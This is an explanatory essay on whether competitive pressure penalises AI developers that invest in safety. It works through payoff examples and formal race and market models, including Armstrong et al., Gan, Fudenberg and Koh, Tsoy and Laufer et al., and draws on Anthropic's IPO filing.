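# Does competition penalise AI developers that spend on safety alone?

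## What it means for safety spending to be penalised

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI train and sell access to general-purpose models, which can write software, answer questions and do many other tasks. They compete for customers, investors and a place at the frontier, among the makers of the most capable models. They also spend money and time making their models less likely to cause harm. Most of that effort is voluntary, so a rival can spend much less.

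The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research to which more than 100 experts contributed, states that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages" against firms that put speed first. For example, a developer that delays a release for more testing could lose market share to a less cautious competitor. The report describes a similar trade-off between countries. The claim is tentative, and the passage does not estimate the size of the disadvantage. The passage also notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties, which leaves a developer with too little reason to prevent them even when it has no rival. People often treat these two problems as one, though they call for different remedies.

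### What counts as safety spending

Safety spending means the money, staff time, computing power, earlier release dates or features that a developer gives up to make its models less likely to cause harm. How this spending reduces sales depends on what the developer gives up.

Testing and safety research use the same engineers and processors that a developer needs for its next product. Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" in a draft prospectus and said that it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive specialists and safety, according to Wang and Soni's Reuters report *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic had earlier said that safety accounted for about 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July. It also told investors that it may fail to train competitive models or serve its customers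 adequately if it allocates its computing power badly, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (2026).

Security work protects a model against theft, attack and misuse. The developer pays for the engineering, and customers may have to prove who they are before they get access. A customer who dislikes these checks can go to a seller that doesn't require them.

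Delay harms a developer most where being first matters. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list what an early entrant can gain: patents or trade secrets, customers who find it hard to switch, and first pick of scarce hardware, data and researchers. They concede that latecomers can benefit too, by borrowing from the leader's research, learning from its mistakes in the market and waiting for clearer regulation. Some economists argue that these advantages often outweigh the leader's. If that holds for AI, a delay of some months may do little harm. But Anthropic told investors that new models drive its customers' usage and therefore its revenue, which suggests that delaying a model would cost it revenue.

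Developers may also restrict features or decline to build them. Askell and colleagues give the examples of a speed limit on a self-driving car, which makes the car worse at its job, and a company that forgoes all revenue from a facial recognition system by refusing to build it because it may undermine civil liberties. Conditions of use, whatever their purpose, can also put buyers off, but the effect is hard to isolate. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, lists data-retention issues with Anthropic's model Fable among the reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026, along with several unpopular releases and an impressive rival model.

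The safety tax is the extra cost or lost performance that results from adding a precaution to make a model safer. A monopolist would bear it too. Some precautions have no safety tax. For example, making a model reliably do what the user asks makes it both safer and easier to sell, so competition encourages it. The dispute is about safety that buyers do not already pay for as part of a good product.

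### Two developers and one safety measure

Suppose that two developers each sell 100 units of access at a price of 1, and that each unit costs 0.6 to supply. Each developer earns 100 × (1 − 0.6) = 40. A safety measure costs 5, and a developer that adopts it alone also loses 10 sales to its rival, perhaps because its model comes out later or refuses more requests.

The developer that adopts the measure alone sells 90 units and earns 36, then pays 5 for it and keeps 31. Its rival sells 110 units and earns 44. If both adopt the measure, neither has an advantage, so each sells 100 units as before and keeps 35.

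Adopting alone therefore costs a developer 9. Of this, 5 is the cost of safety itself, which the developer would pay even if its rival did the same. The other 4 is the competitive penalty, the part of a developer's loss from safety spending that arises only because its rivals do not spend likewise. Here it is the margin of 0.4 on each of the 10 sales that moved to the rival. The rival gains that 4, so the penalty is a transfer between the two firms, and the measure costs them 5 in total. The competitive penalty can be large even when the cost of safety is low, if buyers switch easily, and there is no penalty, however high the cost, if every rival pays it too.

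This case has only one of the two defining features of a prisoner's dilemma. As in that game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If its rival skips the measure, a developer earns 40 by skipping it too and 31 by adopting it. If its rival adopts the measure, the developer earns 44 by skipping it and 35 by adopting it. But in a prisoner's dilemma both players would be better off if both cooperated, whereas here both firms earn more when neither adopts the measure (40 each) than when both do (35 each). If the unsafe models do damage, people outside the two firms suffer it.

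In economics, an externality is a harm or benefit to people who are neither the seller nor the buyer. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that makes non-consensual intimate images, where the victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the product.

An agreement between the two developers cannot help the victims of an externality, because the only agreement both would willingly sign is to omit the safety measure. Pressure to adopt it has to come from outside, through a safety rule, a tax, liability law or buyers who will pay more. A rule that binds both firms removes the competitive penalty but still leaves each firm 5 poorer, so both have a reason to lobby against it.

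Liability may not lead a developer to adopt a safety measure alone, even if courts make it pay for all the harm it causes. Say that each unsafe developer does 6 of harm to outsiders and must pay the full 6. Adoption is now worthwhile for society, because it costs 5 and prevents 6 of harm. Yet if sales and prices stay as they were, a developer that skips the measure alongside its rival keeps 34, while one that adopts alone keeps 31. The liability bill would have to exceed 9, the total loss from adopting alone, before either firm moved first. With a bill between 5 and 9, however, both firms would gain from a rule requiring the measure, which they would otherwise have fought. Askell and colleagues argue more generally that even where liability, regulation and customers already give a developer some reason for care, competition can push its safety spending below what it would choose if it were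 sure of being first.

### When a disaster would hurt both firms

A shared hazard is a disaster that would hurt every developer, whichever of them caused it. Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic described one to investors, saying that even if its own models do no harm, a serious incident involving any frontier model could bring reputational damage, public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry. Companies that sell shares in the United States must list whatever might hurt the investment, so the passage shows that Anthropic finds the hazard plausible enough to disclose, but it does not indicate how large the hazard is.

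We can add such a hazard to the example by assuming that each firm without the measure costs itself and its rival 4 each in expected losses. If neither adopts, each firm loses 8 and keeps 32. If both adopt, the hazard disappears and each keeps 35. If only one adopts, each firm still loses 4, which leaves the adopter with 27 and its rival with 40.

| Who adopts the measure | Profits, externality only | Profits with a shared hazard |
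|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 each | 32 each |
| One | 31 for the adopter, 44 for its rival | 27 for the adopter, 40 for its rival |
| Both | 35 each | 35 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm still does better by skipping the measure, whether its rival skips it (32 against 27) or adopts it (40 against 35), but now both firms do better if both adopt it (35 each) than if both skip it (32 each).

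Whether a shared hazard produces the dilemma depends on its size. Suppose one unsafe developer inflicts a loss of *h* on each firm. Two firms prefer joint adoption to none once 2*h* exceeds 5, and a firm adopts alone once *h* exceeds 9, so the dilemma arises when *h* is between 2.5 and 9. Below that range, the firms prefer to go without the measure. Above it, each firm adopts the measure without an agreement. Adding developers lowers the bottom of the range because each one's hazard adds to the total. Five firms would favour joint adoption once *h* passed 1. It is uncertain where real developers fall. Askell and colleagues expect competition to weaken safety in at least some circumstances, but they leave open whether an AI race will produce a problem of this kind and how bad it would be.

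Their analysis also shows what could get firms out of it. Let *p* be the probability that a firm assigns to its rival's adopting. Adopting is rational when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*,

where *a* is the firm's payoff if both adopt, *b* its payoff if it adopts alone, *c* its payoff if only the rival adopts, and *d* its payoff if neither does. Cooperation becomes more attractive as *a* or *b* rises and as *c* or *d* falls. Greater trust, a higher *p*, often helps too. In the shared-hazard example it does nothing. The left side comes to 27 + 8*p* and the right side to 32 + 8*p*, so skipping the measure wins by 5 however sure a firm is of its rival.

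The payoffs have to change first. A fine of more than 5 on any developer without the measure would be enough. A weaker sanction can make each firm's choice depend on whether it trusts the other to adopt the measure. If a court charged a developer 6 only when it fell below its rival's standard, *c* would drop from 40 to 34, and each firm would adopt the measure if it put the chance of the other adopting it above five in six. Askell and colleagues note that repeated dealings also help, because a firm can retaliate later against a rival that cheats. They add that very rapid AI development would leave little time for retaliation, making the contest more like a single round. Race models, formal models in which the largest reward goes to whoever first reaches some capability, describe that situation.

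Developers can start the remedy for a shared hazard themselves, because each gains 3 by moving from no adoption to joint adoption and would vote for a rule or contract that achieved it. Either would be hard to enforce, since a firm gains 5 by quietly dropping the measure while its rival keeps it. Enforcement therefore requires inspection and the power to punish firms that drop the measure.

Anthropic's position in 2026 looks much like the shared-hazard case. It warned investors that other developers might not take comparable precautions, and that its own might not be enough to offset the resulting risks, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* (2026). Anthropic corresponds to the firm left with 27 in the example, which pays for safety and still bears its rival's hazard. On thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic will not slow the frontier alone and wants the whole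 industry to slow it together. A firm that faced only an externality and cared only about profit would have no reason to want joint restraint.

The inference is weak, though, because developers may care about more than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Such a company might favour joint restraint for the sake of outsiders. Askell and colleagues assume pure profit-seeking as a kind of worst case, because they think a developer's other motives will usually push it towards safety.

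### What buyers would have to pay

Buyers could make up the lone adopter's lost earnings by paying more, without any rule or agreement. With an externality alone, the adopter sells 90 units and earns 9 less than before, so it breaks even if each buyer pays 9 ÷ 90 = 0.10 more, a tenth above the market price. With the shared hazard, it earns only 5 less, because adopting the measure spares it a loss of 4, and the break-even premium falls to 5 ÷ 90, or about 0.056. Both figures assume that the higher price drives away no customers beyond the 10 already lost. If those 10 had stayed, a premium of 0.05 would have covered the measure in the externality case, so the competitive penalty doubles the premium that the remaining buyers must pay.

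A buyer has a financial reason to pay for a safety measure that protects the buyer, but no more financial reason than the seller to pay for one that protects strangers. Buyers must also be able to tell a safe model from an unsafe one, and Askell and colleagues doubt that most can, any more than passengers can judge aviation software. Anthropic told investors that it believes "the market will reward" reliable and secure systems, but Wang and Soni report that it also said the returns on its safety investments are unclear.

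### Why factory workers come into it

Factory workers who are paid for each unit they produce (a piece rate) face a similar problem. Some groups deliberately produce less than they could, a practice called output restriction, because they fear that management will respond to high earnings by cutting the rate (the ratchet effect). A worker who holds back loses pay at once, while everyone on the job benefits if the rate isn't cut, including colleagues who never slowed down. A developer that restrains itself alone under a shared hazard is in much the same position. According to the theory of output restriction, whether holding back survives competition depends heavily on whether workers can see one another's output and punish a colleague who exceeds the agreed level. The theory is less useful where the harm is purely an externality, because workers restrict output to protect their own pay and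 conditions. A group with nothing of its own to protect would have no reason to hold back, however closely its members watched each other.

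## Models of an AI race in which safety loses

In the earlier example, a developer that adopted a safety measure alone lost 10 of its 100 sales. In a race it can lose far more, because whatever it spends on safety makes it less likely to win the largest reward. Askell and colleagues made this argument in words. Formal models also calculate how far safety would fall and identify when it wouldn't. They assume values for prizes and dangers that nobody has measured, so they are better at showing what the competitive penalty depends on than how large it is.

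### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and later work still builds on it. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ* with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins.

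The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' safety levels do not affect the risk. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, a disaster hurts all teams equally because each gets 0, so it is a shared hazard.

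Suppose neither of two teams knows its own capability or its rival's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research when they wrote, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. If both teams choose the same safety level *s*, each wins half the time. Now suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*.

1. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the team gains *εse*/*μ*.
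2. In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. That costs it *ε*/2.
3. Neither team wants to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost, so *se*/*μ* = 1/2 and *s* = *μ*/(2*e*). If that comes to more than 1, both teams choose total safety.

With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, both teams settle at *s* = 0.5, and the chance of a disaster is 50%.

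If both teams begin with total safety, each expects a payoff of 0.5. One team can raise its expected payoff to 0.54 by cutting its safety to about 0.82, because it then wins two races in three. Its rival responds with a cut of its own, and the cuts continue until both teams' safety is at 0.5, where each expects a payoff of only 0.25. A team that then returned to total safety alone would win one race in eight, halving its expected payoff to 0.125. If both returned, each would expect 0.5 again, so the lone team's loss is entirely a competitive penalty.

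### More teams, and more knowledge

With *n* teams that know nothing about capabilities, the safety level becomes *μ*/(*en*). Five teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1 choose 0.2, so the chance of a disaster is 80%. Cutting safety by *ε* still raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, but each team now wins only one race in five, so the extra danger less often turns its win into a disaster.

A team that knows its own capability *x*, but not its rivals', chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). With two teams and *e* = 1, that is *x*/2. Stronger teams therefore take more precautions than weaker ones. The most capable team still wins, but its safety level depends on how capable it is.

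When everyone knows everyone's capability, the outcome depends on the leader's margin *Δ* over the second team. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, which is also roughly its chance of success if it wins. If it stays behind, its expected payoff from the leader's AI is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is not worth it if *s* is at most *Δ*/*e*, so the leader sets *s* to *Δ*/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 1, the leader's AI has only a 20% chance of success.

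The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *μ* = 1:

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The race is safest in every column when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Otherwise, whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on their enmity, meaning how much they mind losing. At lower enmity, knowing everyone's capability can be safer, because a leader that knows it is well ahead can take precautions with less risk of losing.

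Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking. A larger field then makes a weak, reckless team less likely to win. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of a disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

### When developers copy whatever pays

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team works out its best reply to the others, whereas in Han and colleagues' *To regulate or not* (2019), developers copy strategies that earn more. Reaching supremacy in some field of AI takes *W* rounds of development. A safe developer pays a cost *c* and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves faster. Developers earn revenue along the way, and there is a large prize at the end. An unsafe developer may be caught and may suffer a disaster, which hurts only that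 developer.

A simplified version shows how selection can work against safety. Suppose the race is short, so the prize far outweighs everything else, and an unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. Let *p* be the probability that a disaster destroys the unsafe developer's winnings. Earnings are measured per round, with the whole prize worth 1 at normal speed.

- Two safe developers share the prize and earn 0.5 each.
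- An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize sooner and earns 1.5 × (1 − *p*). The safe one earns nothing.
- Two unsafe developers share the prize sooner and earn 0.75 × (1 − *p*) each.

Developers as a group do better with safety when 0.5 exceeds 0.75 × (1 − *p*), or when *p* is above one third. But developers copy those who earn more, and in a population split evenly between the two strategies, a safe developer earns 0.25 on average while an unsafe one earns 1.125 × (1 − *p*). Safe developers earn more only when *p* is above about 78%. When *p* is between 33% and 78%, developers would all be better off safe, but the unsafe ones earn more and others copy them. For an unsafe speed of *v*, this range runs from 1 − 1/*v* to 1 − 1/(3*v*).

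This zone is strikingly wide, given that each developer bears the full consequences of its own recklessness. The safe developer loses out because it earns nothing whenever it meets a faster rival that survives. When the risk is below one third, the unsafe strategy is better even for the developers as a group, so a rule requiring precautions would leave them worse off. But that calculation leaves out everyone who is not a developer, and including them would lower the risk at which a rule is justified.

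In a long race (large *W*), revenue along the way matters more than a distant prize, so a developer has more reason to worry about being caught and less reason to hurry. A precaution that would lose in a short race can therefore survive.

### Computing power and the number of firms

Policy could also change the price of computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), by Jensen and colleagues, concerns this price and the safety tax. A higher price leaves every developer with less computing power for both safety and performance, and it isn't obvious which would fall more. Suppose that halving a developer's computing power halves its model's performance but reduces its safety work by only 30%. If danger depends on performance relative to safety, a higher price would then reduce it. But if safety work shrank faster than performance, a higher price would increase the danger, and a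 subsidy might be better. A government would therefore need to know how both safety work and performance respond to computing power before it could tell whether a tax on chips would increase or reduce danger.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also consider how the number of firms affects the race. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most mental work at least as well as people, and divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the industry as a whole spends more of it on speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

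They also find a critical market size. Firms can expect to gain from reaching AGI below that size, but above it they race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists teach, reports Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well "participate and hope to be the one that wins". A firm in this position would lose by dropping out but would welcome a rule that slowed everyone.

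More resources per firm always bring AGI forward. If the number of firms is below the critical size, extra resources can also lower the risk of catastrophe, because firms can put them into safety as well as speed. Above that size, extra resources raise the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry, and the frontier roughly fits that description if only a handful of developers can reach AGI. The effect of a limit depends on the critical size, which nobody has estimated for the actual market.

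### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

The models so far show that rivalry speeds up development, but they don't separate its effect from that of other reasons to hurry. Even a monopolist, for example, would want its profits sooner. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, splits the incentive to hurry into three parts and quantifies each.

Gan's model follows three labs from the point when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research. Slower research leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up before the most dangerous models arrive. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize, and each month of head start multiplies a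 lab's odds of beating a rival by about 1.08.

If one of three labs delays by a month while the other two carry on, discounting lowers its expected payoff by 0.25%, because the payoff comes later, and its worse odds of winning the prize lower it by another 2.5%. The 2.5% is the competitive penalty, since it would vanish if all three labs waited. The delay also makes a catastrophe less likely, but it removes only a third of the hazard that a joint delay would remove. The lab therefore waits only if a month's joint delay would lower the cumulative hazard by at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3 percentage points. Labs acting together would accept the same delay for a reduction of 0.25 points.

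Gan divides the 8.3 as follows: 0.25 for discounting, 0.50 for the hazard externality (each lab's neglect of the danger it creates for the other two) and 7.5 for the contest. The outcomes differ enormously:

| Incentives facing the three labs | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
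| No reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If we remove the contest first, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction under the joint rule. If we remove the hazard externality first, the contest accounts for only the remaining 39%. The contest's share depends on the order because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the benefit of waiting triples the weight of every private reason to hurry, including the prize. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%.

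I would not lean on the 7.5, however, and neither does Gan, who calls the numbers illustrative.

 

The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that split. The contest part is therefore what discounting and the hazard externality don't explain. With a 25% starting risk of catastrophe, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and the hazard externality becomes the larger force. If the starting risk is below about 12%, or the period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed behaviour.

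Adding labs also raises the risk. Two racing labs put 11% of their computing power into capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four put in 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% chance. Gan gives each new lab its own computing power, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool. Both find more danger with more firms, which is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on this choice. If each extra lab in Gan's model also adds its own hazard, individual labs may slow down while the total risk still rises.

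According to the Harris School of Public Policy, a firm that can convincingly commit to caution should lead its competitors to slow down as well. Rivals do slow down in Gan's model, but not by much. When one lab adopts the jointly best pace alone, its two rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. Rivals may not respond to small acts of restraint, or may even speed up, if the prize is small compared with what every surviving lab keeps.

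### Two firms that can respond to each other

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share and keeps it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can observe each other and change speed at any moment, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

Each firm's speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, between 0 and 1, and firms can "pace" by advancing at that same speed. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and it may become more likely as the gap grows. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's, where *α* is larger than *β*.

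Two comparisons determine what happens. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). When the hazard of racing is below that figure, racing is worth the danger and the firms cannot keep up permanent pacing. But a firm whose rival will race regardless gives up (1 − *g*)*α* by slowing down, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. Only a hazard above this higher figure stops racing from sustaining itself. In between, both outcomes are stable, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects of the other. (The hazard in these comparisons is an average that allows for the danger rising as the race goes on.)

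For example, let *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, so that the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, either outcome is possible. Two level firms each get a payoff of 0.40 if both pace and about 0.34 if both race. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that, at this hazard, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3396 if it paces until its rival catches up and the rival never stops racing, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. Slowing down briefly and alone therefore lowers the firm's payoff by only about 1.5%, but that is enough to make racing the better choice. If the rival instead starts pacing once it has caught up, both firms pace permanently.

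In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is easier to sustain when safety research progresses faster, the hazard is greater and firms are more patient. The effect of the hazard implies that firms may cooperate best on the most dangerous technology. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes instead that players race however large the catastrophe would be. The results seem to differ because the models make different assumptions about whether a firm's own choice changes the danger. If a rival will deploy an equally risky system anyway, the firm suffers the disaster whether or not it holds back, so the size of the loss doesn't affect its decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down lowers the danger, at least for a while, and its rival may follow.

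Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. Suppose a firm's progress stays secret, and earns nothing, until it deploys the model after a lag *L*. A firm that starts racing in secret gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can respond, and keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and survives at any lag if the hazard is high enough. In between, the threat of a race deters cheating only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's condition gives a longest tolerable lag of about 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, it is about 0.09, or a seventh as long. They suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten the lag.

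This appears to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous. Their teams choose once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only cut its safety further. In a repeated race, firms can respond to each other, so knowledge also lets them punish a rival that speeds up. A developer's progress is visible over months and years, so the repeated race is probably closer to the current market, unless the final stretch is too quick for anyone to react.

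Even then, visibility does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a separate model in which firms cannot restart once they stop, and the danger comes from advancing the technology rather than from having it. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, no race goes beyond a certain point, provided the danger eventually outweighs the profits from continuing. If news of a stop travels very slowly, neither firm may ever stop, and disaster is then certain. Firms may also suspect that a rival will never stop. At moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster news can then prevent an early stop, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped first. Firms stop early again only if news travels much faster.

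### Changing the assumptions

The penalty in these models is severe because one firm takes most of the prize. If the winner in Armstrong and colleagues' two-team race (with *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities) had to give the loser a quarter of its prize, both teams would raise their safety from 0.5 to 0.75. If it had to give a third, both would choose total safety. In Gan's model, when arriving early matters half as much, labs cut their research share from 50% to 8%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead and all would slow to the jointly best pace. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and publishing would also help foreign rivals, whom the model omits. The effect of sharing the prize still matters for the AI market, where customers can use several models, because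 a developer that comes second may keep a good business, and the more it keeps, the less it loses from a delay.

Another assumption is that safety slows a developer down. If precautions did not lower a team's score in Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team would choose total safety, because it would gain nothing from skimping. The same happens with two uninformed teams once *μ* reaches 2, because skill then matters enough that skimping gains a team little. Safety work that is more effective or slows developers less therefore helps, though rivals may use part of the benefit to go faster. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the labs increase their capability research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to 54%. By the same reasoning, Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits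 but not speed, to lower risk without slowing the race.

The last assumption is about who suffers the disaster. Making each developer answer for more of the harm it causes weakens the race. In Gan's model, the risk falls from 75% to 33% when labs count all the hazard they add. But this may not end the race, as the wide zone in Han and colleagues' model suggests. If the harm fell entirely on outsiders, the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* would race, because the hazard to them would be zero, which is below the lower cutoff. In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team race, the winner would then keep its prize even if its AI caused a disaster, so both teams would drop their safety to 0. Each would still expect a payoff of 0.5, the same as if both were completely safe.

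## Models of a market in which buyers pay for safety

When customers pay for safety, as they don't in the race models, competition penalises developers that neglect it. For example, a business that uses a language model to answer its customers loses money if the model invents a refund policy, so it will pay extra for a model that makes fewer such errors and may leave a supplier whose model makes more. Safety is then part of the product's quality, and a developer that neglects it loses sales to one that doesn't.

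### One provider and several competing firms

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, turns this argument into a formal model. One provider sells access to its AI model to several competing downstream firms, which build products on it. The firms might, for example, be travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. The chatbot lowers their running costs, but it sometimes gives legal advice it isn't qualified to give, and the agency then pays a penalty or loses some reputation. The provider bears none of these losses directly.

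Events happen in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect and train on.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The firms choose how much to produce, and prices adjust until buyers take all of it.

Before fees, a firm's cost per unit is *c* = *a* + *b*/*N*ˢ. Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the extra cost of accidents before anyone adds safety data, *N* is the effective amount of safety data, and *s* is how quickly accidents fall as data accumulates. If *s* = 1, doubling the data halves the cost of accidents. The formula follows scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as its training data grows.

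The effective amount of data is *N* = *k* + (1 + *n*)ᵗ, where *k* is the number of examples the firm adds, *n* is the number the provider adds, and *t* is between 0 and 1. The firm's own examples count for more because they fit its business better. If *t* = 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples help a firm about as much as 100 of its own. But the provider's examples help every firm at once.

### Why rivalry raises the firms' safety spending

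A firm adds safety data until the last example costs as much as it adds to profit. Fewer accidents lower a firm's costs, so it can expand, partly by taking sales from other firms. Those taken sales raise its own profit but add nothing to the industry's, so each firm spends more on safety than would maximise their joint profit.

The difference can be large. Tsoy measures how similar the firms' products are from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With five firms and a similarity of 0.5, the equations imply that 57% of the profit a firm gains by cutting its costs comes from its four rivals. The saving is therefore worth 2.33 times as much to the firm as to the industry. If *s* = 1, the firm ends up with about 1.5 times the safety data that would maximise joint profit, but still 3% less than would be best for firms and consumers together, leaving aside any harm to consumers that the firms don't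 pay for.

This is the competitive penalty in reverse, because sales move towards the firm that spends on safety. But if a precaution raised a firm's unit cost slightly, adopting it alone would reduce the firm's profit by 2.33 times as much as adopting it along with everyone else, and the competitive penalty would make up 57% of the lone adopter's loss. Competition therefore magnifies both the gain from a precaution that saves the buyer or seller more than it costs and the loss from one that doesn't.

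More competitors do not always mean more safety. With the same parameter values, each firm in a five-firm market wants about 17% less safety data than each firm in a two-firm market, because it sells less and so gains less from a saving on each unit. The provider has the opposite incentive, since more firms can share the benefit of its work.

### Why the provider may still spend too little

The provider recovers its safety spending only through fees that it negotiates after spending the money. Suppose more safety work would be worth 10 to each of five firms, so together they would pay up to 50 for it. Each firm bargains separately, and if it and the provider have equal bargaining power, its subscription fee rises by only 5. The provider gets 25 in total, so it does the work only if it costs less than that. Fees per token (the small pieces of text that models process) bring in even less, about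 21 in this example. Firms resist these fees more because a firm with higher unit costs loses sales to its rivals.

This shortfall doesn't always make the final product less safe. As long as the firms still add data of their own, they make up the difference, though at a higher cost. Safety falls only if the provider would otherwise have done all the work. In that case, rivalry among the firms also raises what they will pay for safety, so the provider may spend more or less than is best for the industry.

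Tsoy applies the model only to frequent errors with limited effects, not to catastrophes. The model also assumes that extra safety data never makes an AI model less useful, which leaves out refusals and delays that may reduce a developer's sales. The result about overspending concerns developers' customers rather than the developers. In an extension with several providers, competition lowers their fees but doesn't change safety spending, provided that switching is costly for firms. However, firms pair up with providers before anyone invests in safety, so a provider cannot win customers by being safer. The model supports the claim that businesses will pay for reliable AI, but it doesn't show whether a careful developer would outcompete a careless one.

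### A safety standard that lowers safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a rule can make the developer of a general-purpose model underspend on safety even more. In the simplest version of their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI model, and one specialist firm adapts it for a particular use. Revenue rises with the safety of the final product. Each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds, and the two agree on how to divide the revenue before either starts work.

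If the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally and all the constants in the model are 1, each adds 0.25 of safety, so the product reaches 0.50 and each company earns 0.1875. If a regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, the developer can stop its safety work, because the specialist must make up the difference or leave the market. The specialist does all the safety work and earns only 0.005, while the developer's earnings rise to 0.245. The product is slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

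With an equal split, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, so safety can fall by up to a quarter. A standard of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the final product doubles safety, and each company earns 0.25. Neither would do this much safety work without the rule, because each would pay the full cost of its extra work and receive only half of the revenue. Both would therefore support the rule, whereas the two firms in the earlier externality example would lobby against theirs.

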